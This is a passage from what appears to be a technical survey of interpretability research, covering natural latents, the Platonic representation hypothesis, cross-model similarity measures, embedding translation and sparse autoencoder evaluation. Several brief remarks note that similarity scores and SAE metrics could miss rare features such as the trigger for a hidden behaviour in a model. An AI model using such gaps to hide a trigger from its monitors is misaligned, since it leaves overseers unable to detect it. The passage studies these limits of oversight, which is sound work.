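Wentworth acknowledges that the theorem is not always robust when agents agree only approximately. For example, suppose Alice is sure that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the same string of 10,000 random bits, while Bob thinks there is a 0.1% chance that they are two unrelated strings. For Alice, the string is a perfect natural latent. By a standard measure, Bob's probabilities differ from hers by only about 0.0014 bits. Yet under his probabilities, each string leaves an average of about 10 bits of uncertainty about the other, so the redundancy error is about 10 bits, compared with 0 under Alice's.

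### Which labelled concepts would be fair to test

If a labelled concept is a natural latent, any model that meets the theorem's conditions must encode it. It would then be fair to test whether a method can find the concept in such a model, because the tester would not have to assume that the model shares human concepts.

Redundancy alone is enough for this purpose. Suppose the two parts are the halves of a document. Either half is usually enough to tell whether the document is in French, so "French text" is close to redundant. It is not a natural latent, because the halves also share a topic and an author and so remain dependent given the language. But a mediator determines anything redundant, so a model whose latent variables account for the dependence between the halves must encode the language.

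By the same reasoning, SAEBench's questions about programming languages look fair. Its first-letter test falls outside the theorem, since the rest of a document seldom determines the first letter of a particular word. The concept of three also falls outside it, at least for three objects on a floor, because you can't tell from any single object how many there are. The theorem gives no reason to think that a model has or lacks these concepts. A model may well need spelling or counting for other reasons.

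A test can be unfair even when its target is fair. The theorem guarantees only that the information is present, which is the first of the three criteria for representation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt. The model may not use the information, and a simple classifier may not be able to read it. In Othello-GPT, for example, whether a disc is "mine" and whose turn it is together determine the disc's colour, but an SAE latent for either variable alone would predict the colour no better than chance.

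The theorem also can't correct for features that a test leaves out, because Bob's latent variable may contain any amount of information beyond what Alice's contains.

### Has anyone measured it?

Nobody appears to have measured whether the concepts in a trained language model are natural. In 2021 Wentworth planned to compute the compact summaries in a simulated environment, train networks there and see which summaries they learned. He eventually wanted a "thermometer for abstractions", an algorithm that could examine any environment and list its abstractions in a standard form. If it returned recognisable human concepts when applied to the real world, that would be strong evidence for human compatibility. But computing the summaries by brute force was impractical, and the project turned largely to theory.

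Wentworth later ran simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, but used an older definition based on information that survives over long distances. The only calculation in *Natural Latents* is the one about the coin. Wentworth and Lorell see their work as part of a general theory of agents and discourage applying it directly to language models, so using it to judge benchmarks goes beyond what they claim.

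Redundancy should be easier to check than mediation. For a labelled concept, researchers could train one classifier on the first halves of documents and another on the second halves, then measure how much uncertainty about the label each leaves. To check mediation, they would have to show that nothing besides the concept connects the two halves, which is much harder for ordinary text.

### Gaps in the theory

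Critics have pointed out that the theory is about information, not how a mind stores it. Alice's latent variable could be a function of Bob's that nobody could compute in practice, as with encrypted data. This matters for interpretability, where the difficulty is usually in reading information that is certainly in the activations. Wentworth agreed this was a gap and made it a focus of later work.

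Another difficulty is that the results depend on how one divides the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line, at positions such as 3 and 5, or −5 and −3. If the two parts are the positions, the side is redundant, because one can tell the side from either particle. If the parts are instead the midpoint (4 or −4) and the difference between the positions (−2 in both cases), the side is no longer redundant, because one can't tell it from the difference.

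Wentworth replies that physics favours some divisions over others. Things mostly affect what is near them, so it makes little sense to use variables that mix distant places, and the result doesn't depend on how one describes the inside of each place. That is a reasonable answer for gases and gears, although physicists do use some variables that mix distant places, such as midpoints. The right parts are less clear for a language model, which might divide its observations into words, documents or everything one author wrote.

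There may also be too many natural latents. Adragna gives the example of a collection of dogs, which share whatever makes them dogs. Any group within the collection, such as the grey dogs with three legs, shares that and something more, so it could have its own natural latent. Ten dogs can form 1,013 groups of two or more. Such concepts would be translatable under the theorem, but it doesn't predict which of them a model would learn.

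### Do minds need the same goals?

Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that shared concepts depend mostly on the minds that hold them, which need similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", however natural blue may be.

Harwood's main example is a game on a board of 36 pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. One player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. It could store a separate rule for every pixel and have no general concepts if it had plenty of memory, but with little memory it would probably learn "top half" and "bottom half". Another player with the same senses and memory scores for white pixels around the edge and black ones in the middle, so it would learn "edge" and "middle" instead.

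Harwood concludes that the hypothesis needs so many conditions that it risks becoming trivial, since identical minds in identical surroundings would share concepts anyway. Wentworth replies that minds need mostly the same environment, but not the same senses, limits or goals. For example, people can't see radio waves or infrared, but they came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. Wentworth expects a narrow system to use only some of the natural abstractions, and a highly capable, general one to be able to use nearly all of them. If highly capable, general systems with different goals and limits didn't converge on the same abstractions, Wentworth would count that as evidence against the hypothesis.

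This makes the hypothesis testable, but only for systems that everyone accepts as general enough. Otherwise its defenders could explain away any failure by saying that one of the systems was too narrow. Harwood's players are certainly too narrow. Their game also falls outside Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, because it starts from a random board where no pixel helps to predict another, which leaves no natural latent except a constant. The concept "top half" comes entirely from the scoring rule. A network's training objective could give it concepts in the same way, and the theorem would not guarantee that anyone else had them.

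### Convergence that depends on circumstances

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026) accepts that different minds often arrive at the same concepts but offers a more modest explanation. It proposes that concepts converge when minds learn from similar data under similar pressures, and compares this to the evolution of body shape. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar shapes, because both needed to swim fast. Their shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which have none, evolved a quite different body.

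Some of these pressures apply almost everywhere. Storing and processing information takes resources, so any mind gains by compressing what it knows. An exact physical description of an apple would need about $10^{25}$ numbers, but for many purposes its position and momentum are enough. On this view, aliens would probably have arithmetic and the idea of a solid object. They would probably acquire "chair", "money" and "promise" only if they studied people or learned from human data, as language models do.

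Other conditions are more local, such as a network's design. The essay's main evidence that human-like visual concepts depend partly on design is Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution image classifier. The stronger attacks described earlier weaken this example, but they support the essay's broader point that a network can agree with people on ordinary images and still differ from them when someone searches for disagreements.

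One reader replied that the pressures that matter for natural abstractions, to predict well and to save time and memory, are close to universal. The reader added that the hypothesis would lose the strength that made it interesting if minds had to share much more than that. The reader also found it unclear how the two hypotheses differ, but they seem to differ in what an evaluator should expect after a change in training. A concept that is natural in the strong sense should survive a new architecture or objective, but if it is only convergent, researchers would have to check again, because a test that was fair for one model might be unfair for the next.

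The essay applies this to moral concepts. A model's concept of goodness might match ours in nearly every case that people have thought to test, but differ from ours when a powerful system optimises hard for what the model classifies as good. A probe trained on ordinary examples could score very well whether or not the two concepts differ under such optimisation.

Finding familiar concepts in models trained on human data can't settle which hypothesis is right, because both predict it. The same is true of much of the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the proposal that separately trained networks are coming to represent the world in the same way. Systems with different data, senses and goals would be a better test.

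## Evidence that different networks, and people, represent things alike

Researchers often test whether different networks come to represent things alike by comparing an image network with a language model, because the two learn from different kinds of data. They check whether items with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. They can't compare the activations number by number, because one network may use 768 dimensions and another 4,096, and the individual dimensions don't correspond.

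### Measuring similarity

The measure at the centre of the debate is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Researchers run the same $n$ items through both networks and, for each item $i$, find the $k$ other items with the closest activations. If $N^A(i)$ and $N^B(i)$ are the two sets of neighbours, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|N^A(i) \cap N^B(i)|}{k} .$$

To compare an image network with a language model, they use pictures with captions and give each network its half of the pair.

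Suppose two networks each place five items along a line.

| Item | Position in A | Nearest in A | Position in B | Nearest in B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | Dog | 1 | Dog | Yes |
| Dog | 2 | Wolf | 0 | Cat | No |
| Wolf | 3 | Dog | 5 | Car | No |
| Car | 10 | Bus | 7 | Wolf | No |
| Bus | 11 | Car | 10 | Car | Yes |

With $k = 1$, the networks agree on two items out of five and score 0.4. Two unrelated networks would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.25 here. With $k = 2$, the same positions give a score of 0.9, and the chance score is 0.5. A larger $k$ makes the test coarser, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing $k$ and $n$.

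Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also accounts for how far apart items are. It builds a table for each network of how similar every pair of items is, then measures how well the two tables match once the averages are subtracted. A score of 1 means they match perfectly apart from overall scale. The two networks above have a CKA of 0.83. If the bus were at 100 instead of 10 in network B, every item would keep its nearest neighbour, but CKA would fall to 0.48. Researchers call CKA a global measure because every pair counts, however distant, and call neighbour overlap a local one.

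### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on a standard set of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker models differed more from one another. They then compared language models with vision models on pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours matched those of the vision models. The highest score was 0.16, with $k = 10$ and 1,024 pairs, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten.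 Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement, with noise accounting for the rest, or poor agreement.

They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved that convergence happens in an idealised world, for networks that learn which observations tend to occur together. In such a network, the similarity between observations $a$ and $b$ approaches, up to a constant,

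$$\log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} .$$

If orange things appear in 10% of scenes but in 20% of scenes near something red, this is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either. The probabilities are then the same for pictures and sentences, so both networks learn the same similarities.

Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and no picture fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that networks can converge only as far as their inputs carry the same information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions increased the agreement between the networks.

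### What remains after shuffling

In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked what the scores would be if the networks had nothing in common. For neighbour overlap, the answer is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the size of the networks. For CKA, it grows with the number of dimensions. A formula in a later paper, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, gives the average CKA after random pairing as

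$$\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1} ,$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are roughly the numbers of dimensions along which each network's activations vary. With 1,024 items, the average is 0.10 if both numbers are 100 and 0.39 if both are 400. Larger models could therefore look more alike for no deeper reason than their size.

Deeper networks are also more likely to look alike by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer networks allow 2,304.

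Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and repeating the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. If $c$ is the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\ 0\right) .$$

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours but not on the distances between them. They therefore proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

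### How near is a neighbour?

Even the local agreement may be coarser than it appears. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be only loosely related to it because the set contains nothing closer. In a much larger set, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

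Koepke and colleagues tested this with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. With $k = 10$, the overlap fell from 0.135 among 1,024 candidates to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. When $k$ grew with the set, so that each item's neighbours were always the nearest 1%, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

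Short captions explain only part of the gap. When Koepke and colleagues used machine-written captions of up to 500 words, agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words and remained well below that between two vision models. They also found that the most recent language models no longer follow the original trend when ability is measured with reasoning tests.

Shi and colleagues reply that a fixed $k$ covers shorter distances in a larger set, so the score falls at least partly because what the test measures has changed. That explanation is fair, but two identical representations would score 1 at any $k$, so the low scores still count against full convergence.

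### Trees, distances and layers

In September, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) offered a different reading of Gröger and colleagues' result. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain why the two measures gave different results. Separating these explanations required a global measure that ignores distances.

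They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item. In the five-item example, the tree for network A links cat to dog, dog to wolf, wolf to car and car to bus. The tree for B is the same except that it links wolf to cat instead of dog. The trees share three of their four links, so the overlap is 0.75. One shared link, wolf to car, joins the animals to the vehicles, which no nearest-neighbour link in network A does.

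After the shuffling correction, tree overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then gave shared links less credit if their lengths differed. When a link lost about 60% of its credit for a 10% difference in length, neighbour scores fell to 39% of their original value and tree scores to 35%. The rule was bound to lower scores somewhat, but the trend with model size also flattened as the rule became stricter. They concluded that networks converge on which items are related, locally and globally, and much less on how far apart the items are.

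Shi and colleagues, writing in October, think the tree adds little. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they became more common in larger models.

Their more important objection is that the shuffling correction can reverse the order of two models because of chance similarity in layers other than their best-matching ones. Suppose a small language model has a best CKA of 0.50 with some vision model and a larger one has 0.60, both in middle layers where chance would give 0.10. Correcting at those layers gives 0.44 and 0.56, which keeps the larger model ahead. Now suppose another layer has a higher chance level, 0.20 in the small model and 0.45 in the large one. Because the correction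 searches all the layers again after each shuffle, it subtracts roughly these higher levels. The calibrated scores become 0.38 and 0.27, which puts the small model ahead.

Shi and colleagues found that this can happen in practice. The table shows how strongly CKA rose with size in four families of language models, measured by rank correlation and averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Uncorrected | After correcting the best-layer score |
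|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With the middle or last layer chosen in advance, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. But the trends are fragile in other ways. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a significant result. In BLOOMZ, scaling the activations differently reversed the middle-layer trend, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

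Gröger and colleagues' correction is still a sound way to test whether any layers match better than chance. It is less suited to comparing models of different sizes, which the argument about convergence requires. So it remains open whether vision and language models are converging globally, and even the local trend depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Both sides find more agreement than chance would produce, but none of these results shows that the models are approaching a single representation.

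Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, two networks with different training objectives can put all the distances in the same order and differ only in how they stretch them. But in real vision and language models, such stretching explained only about 0.1% or less of the disagreement about distances after they fitted a straight line. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says that researchers don't agree on what the networks are supposed to be converging to.

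### Translating without a dictionary

Networks that handle the same kind of data have much more similar representations. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector. They built a translator, vec2vec, that converts one model's vectors into another's and was trained without examples of the same passage encoded by both models.

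They trained it on vectors for a million passages from one model and vectors for a million different passages from the other. Part of the training made the translated vectors harder for a second network to distinguish from real ones, as that network learned to tell the difference. Another part required a vector translated there and back to end up close to where it started. A third preserved the similarities between passages. This can work only if the two sets of vectors have nearly the same shape, and if that shape is irregular enough that one way of fitting them together is clearly best.

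To test a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether it was closer to the correct vector than to any of about 8,000 others. Between the models Granite and GTR, which have different designs, translations were correct 99% of the time in both directions. Without translation, the rate was zero. Across all pairs of text-only models in this test, translations were correct between 82% and 100% of the time.

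The method did much worse further from its training data. On medical records, the rate was 60% from Granite to GTR but only 1% from GTR to another model, E5. The rate ranged from 0 to 72% for translations to or from CLIP, a model that learned from images as well as text. Both sets of training passages came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. Jha and colleagues picked the best of several training runs because the method is unstable. They claim a universal structure only for networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data.

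Within those limits, this is stronger evidence of a common structure than a modest neighbour overlap. But Jha and colleagues tested what the translated vectors still contained by looking for things people had labelled, such as the topics of tweets and the names of diseases. If both models also represented a distinction that nobody had named, the translator might preserve it equally well, and this test would miss it.

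### Do individual features recur?

Two networks can have similar overall geometry without having the same features. Dravid and colleagues (2023), cited by Huh and colleagues, found "Rosetta neurons", individual neurons that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. For language models, researchers could train an SAE on each model, run the same text through both and pair up the latents that fire on the same tokens, all without labels.

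A match between two networks could still mean very little. Heap and colleagues showed that SAEs produce latents for single words even in random networks, so two networks that had learned nothing could both yield a latent for "dog". To show that training led two models to the same feature, researchers would have to compare the matches with those between untrained networks. Matches would be more convincing for latents that depend on context than for those that respond to a single word.

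A missing match is also hard to interpret, because two SAEs may learn different features even from the same model. The features an SAE learns depend on its size, as Leask and colleagues showed, and can depend on its random initialization.

### Comparing networks with brains

Agreement between networks does not show that either one agrees with people. Researchers can test this more directly by comparing a network's activations with brain activity recorded while people or animals view the same images, or while people read the same text. Huh and colleagues cite several such studies in support of their hypothesis, including one by Yamins and colleagues (2014) that links a network's performance at recognising objects to how well it matches the brain. They also cite Conwell and colleagues (2022), who found that training data strongly affects the match.

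*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out what the Platonic hypothesis should predict if brains share the same ideal representation. Larger models should match brain data better than smaller ones, models trained on a wide range of tasks better than those trained on a narrow range, and models that handle several kinds of input better than those that handle one.

A more revealing test would separate the dimensions that many networks share from those found in only one, and check which predict brain responses. If the shared dimensions predicted them much better, agreement between networks would be some evidence that the networks resemble us. Comparisons with the brain have the same measurement problems, too. Gröger and colleagues cite evidence that fitting brain data with very many dimensions can inflate the scores, and that the choice of similarity measure can change which model looks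 most like the brain.

Even a perfect match with the brain would not be a match with human concepts, because much of what the brain does never reaches awareness. For example, the early layers of many vision networks detect edges at particular angles, and so do cells in the visual system. But people can see without having the concept of an edge detector, and neuroscientists had to discover those cells.

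### Are more capable models harder to understand?

Some AI safety researchers have conjectured that a network's concepts become more human-like as its abilities improve, then become alien as it surpasses people. On this view, weak networks have muddled concepts, better ones learn distinctions that people also find useful, and the best ones move on to distinctions that people never needed.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six vision models. Two had learned from images with human class labels, and the other four were newer general-purpose models. For each SAE latent studied, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly, with heatmaps showing where, and an artificial image designed to activate it. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the latent to fire. In the other, they described in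 a few words what it represented. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

The first task improves on an earlier one, in which participants chose which of two new images activated a unit. Colin and colleagues repeated the earlier task for one network, using example images that carried almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, apparently because they could rule out the wrong answer.

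| Model | Training | Location score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Human class labels | 86 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Human class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71 | 0.433 |

All four newer models were harder to understand than ViT-B, the label-trained model of similar size. Colin and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. On average, participants were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, even though it came last on both measures in the table.

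Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on any visual task, and concluded that the two are largely independent. Six models are too few to support that conclusion, because a correlation across six is significant only if its magnitude is about 0.8 or more. The correlations with image classification and with segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions) were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. Those with a third task, grouping parts of an image into objects, were near zero. The data are compatible with no relationship, but also with a fairly strong tendency for better models to be harder to understand.

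A correlation is also the wrong test for a rise followed by a fall. If six models in order of ability had interpretability ranks of 1, 3, 5, 6, 4 and 2, they would fit the conjecture perfectly, but the rank correlation would be only about 0.26. To test the conjecture, researchers would need many models that differ in ability but not in training method. Here the two easiest models to understand were also the only two trained directly on human categories, and that training, rather than ability, might explain the gap.

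Two properties did predict how well people understood a model. One was how tightly its features focused on particular parts of an image. When a feature responds to a whole scene, people can't easily point to what it tracks, even if that is something as familiar as fog. Some of the harder features may therefore be spread across the image rather than foreign to human concepts. The other property was whether the model agreed with people about broad similarities, such as that a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. Agreement about fine visual detail made no clear difference.

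### From agreement to shared concepts

Networks may agree because they learn from the same people. Language models learn from human text, and image networks learn from photographs people chose to take, often with captions people wrote. Koepke and colleagues say that we should expect broad agreement between vision and language models because their internet data overlap. Huh and colleagues note that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

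The cause of the agreement may not matter much for evaluating today's models. If they learn broad categories such as "animal" and "vehicle" from human data, it is reasonable to test whether an interpretability method can find those categories. The cause matters more for a system that learns mainly from its own experiments or from instruments, because agreement that came from human data might not extend to it. The evidence also gives less support to tests of fine distinctions, where vision and language models agree least.

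Two networks can also share a pattern that no person has named, such as the invisible patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' photographs. A shared pattern of this kind would raise a similarity score, just as a shared concept of "dog" would. Similarity between networks is therefore better evidence that a pattern is useful or easy to learn than that people would recognise it.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related point using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when a dog is present, but also when a horse is present in bad light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "dog, or horse in bad light". Even if two networks shared this state and agreed in every case, including the horses in bad light, their agreement would not settle which description is right.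 Landau and Keren argue that researchers must also look at what the rest of the system uses the state for. Without that, they say, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

Similarity measures also miss much of what interpretability researchers want to know. Rotating a network's activations does not change neighbour overlap or CKA, because it preserves every distance and angle. But in Bau and colleagues' experiment, rotation removed most of the concept detectors. So two layers could have a similarity of 1 even if many neurons in one matched human concepts and few in the other did.

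An average over a thousand ordinary items is also a poor guide to rare features. If two networks had no neighbours in common for ten of 1,024 items and identical neighbours for the rest, their overlap would still be about 0.99. If one of them had a feature that none of the items activated, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, the overlap would not change.

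## Scores that need no concept labels

Agreement between two networks does not show that a description of either is correct. Researchers can score a description of a single network in several ways without a list of human concepts, but they must first decide what a good description looks like, and that decision can favour some representations over others.

### Keeping the model's predictions intact

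The most common of these scores measures how well a language model still predicts text when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at one layer. It uses the model's loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Karvonen and colleagues define the "loss recovered" as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0} ,$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is its loss when researchers set the activation to zero.

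If these losses are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the score is $(2.4 - 10)/(2.0 - 10) = 0.95$. Even with this high score, the loss has risen by 0.4, so the model typically gives the right token about a third less probability than before. The score is high mainly because setting an activation to zero raises the loss so much. If researchers instead used the average activation as the baseline and got a loss of 6, the same SAE would score 0.90.

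Losing an alien feature lowers an SAE's score as much as losing a familiar feature with the same effect on predictions. But rare features barely affect the score. If a feature matters for one token in 100,000, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by 0.00005 and the score in the example falls by about 0.000006. An SAE could therefore miss the trigger for a hidden behaviour and still get an excellent score.

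The score also tests only the sum of the SAE's directions, so it can't show whether the individual directions mean anything. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active SAE latent and explain nothing. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table with an entry for each activation the network produces. The sparsity penalty can't rule this out, because only one latent is active at a time.

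Reconstruction remains popular partly because it is precise. In Chanin's audit, it separated SAEs more clearly and stayed steadier during training than any other measure. The other informative measures ranked close variants of one SAE design almost independently, with an average rank correlation of 0.08. But Karvonen and colleagues treat good reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient. The Matryoshka SAEs that did best on artificial data also reconstructed poorly.

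### Counting bits

One way to rule out the lookup table is to charge for the size of the dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to a friend who has the same dictionary. The sender transmits which entries are active and how strongly. Among SAEs that reconstruct equally well, the best is the one that needs the fewest bits. A simple upper limit on the cost of one activation is

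$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) ,$$

where $L_0$ is the number of active entries, $B$ is the number of bits needed for the strength of each, and $\log_2 D$ is the number needed to pick one entry out of $D$. The table applies this to GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, with $B = 7$.

| What the sender transmits | Numbers sent | Dictionary size | Bits per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw activation | 768 | None | 5,376 |
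| A typical SAE's code | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry from a lookup table of all 128-token texts | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 2,006 |

The SAE has the shortest code, although the comparison slightly favors it because its reconstruction loses 7% of the variance and the other two lose nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the lookup table, but that figure multiplies two quantities that their formula adds. The SAE's code is the shortest with either calculation. The formula also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, because the sender transmits it only once, however many activations follow. Leaving them out is reasonable for a dictionary of 25,000 entries but not for a lookup table with more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

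Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries with many active entries produced dots and fragments. Very large, very sparse ones produced near-copies of whole digits from the dataset. The shortest descriptions came from SAEs in between, whose entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Nobody had labelled the strokes, so this is a good sign that compression can favour reusable parts, which ordinary SAE training tends to merge.

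The number of bits depends on the code as well as on the features. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for birds and another for all other animals, half of all inputs contain an animal, and half of those animals are birds. Each entry is then active a quarter of the time, and reporting the two separately takes 0.81 bits each, or 1.62 in total. A sender who first reports whether there is an animal and, if there is, whether it is a bird needs only $1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues take this as a reason to arrange features in trees. But the original two entries would also need only 1.5 bits if the code used the fact that they are never active together, so the saving comes from what the sender and receiver already know about the features.

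Similarly, any description in one general-purpose programming language can be rewritten in another by adding a fixed overhead, the length of a program that translates between them. This overhead is negligible for a huge dataset, but it could exceed the whole description of a single feature. For example, the waves that small networks use to add numbers take one line to describe in a language with cosines, but might need a table of 113 values in a language that has only terms such as "even" and "multiple of eight".

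Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that each feature be understandable on its own, so that an explanation of several features is just the sum of their separate explanations. They justify this by the limits of human memory, since a dictionary of 25,000 features has over 300 million pairs that might interact. Although the requirement doesn't assume human concepts, it is based on a human limitation, and it would count against a network whose features made sense only together.

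### Getting the same answer twice

If an SAE finds variables that a network uses, another SAE trained in the same way should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They paired the latents from two runs to maximize their average similarity. A pair counted as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

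SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of those entries between training runs. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, the figure was 42% for SAEs with about 33,000 entries. Even with nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical SAE's entries appeared in no other run. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

Many of the unshared SAE latents had good English descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. A clear description therefore does not show that a latent is more than an accident of one training run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken as a complete list of the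 model's features.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report consistency as a standard measure of quality. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the dictionary directions from two runs, each of length one, their score is

$$\frac{1}{n} \max_m \sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i \cdot b_{m(i)}| ,$$

the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching $m$. On Pythia-160M, it reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs, a design that keeps a fixed number of entries active. This is less at odds with the 42% above than it seems. If half the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and half 0.65, the average would be 0.80 but only half would pass the threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size, on a different part of the network, and chose the settings that gave the most consistent results. The two studies do disagree about design, since Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs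 less consistent than the older kind.

Song and colleagues support their proposal with a theorem. It assumes that different codes with at most $k$ active entries always produce different activations. Given enough suitable examples, any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data exactly with such codes must then be the same, apart from the order and scale of their entries. Their proof relies on a version that uses $k\binom{D}{k}^2$ examples, where $D$ is the number of dictionary entries. With 16,384 entries and 50 active at a time, that is more than $10^{290}$ examples. The theorem shows that sparsity can in principle single out one dictionary, but it can't guarantee that any practical SAE has found it.

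A consistency score is biased towards common features, though not towards features with names. In Song and colleagues' data, the average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest SAE latents to 0.96 for the most frequent, so a rare feature that mattered for safety could easily look like noise. They also checked the score by having a language model compare descriptions of the matched latents. The most similar directions had the most similar descriptions, which supports the score for features that English can describe but doesn't test it for the others.

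A method can also be consistently wrong, because changing the random seed mainly reveals errors that depend on the seed. A method that ignored the network and always returned the same list of directions would get a perfect score. More realistically, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders learn incorrect features when L0, the number of entries active at once, is set incorrectly. If every run uses the same wrong L0, repeating the run may just repeat the mistake. The same could happen with feature absorption, because the training objective favors turning "mammals" into "mammals except pigs" in every run.

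Inconsistency between runs doesn't prove that a method has failed, either. Song and colleagues built an artificial case with 80 true features and gave the SAEs 160 entries. The SAEs matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Because there were more entries than features, each run could represent the same features differently.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found something similar in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs and checked how often each SAE latent from one run had a close match in the others. Most latents had a match in nearly every other run or in hardly any. Deleting stable latents damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable latents fire less often. Descriptions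 of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

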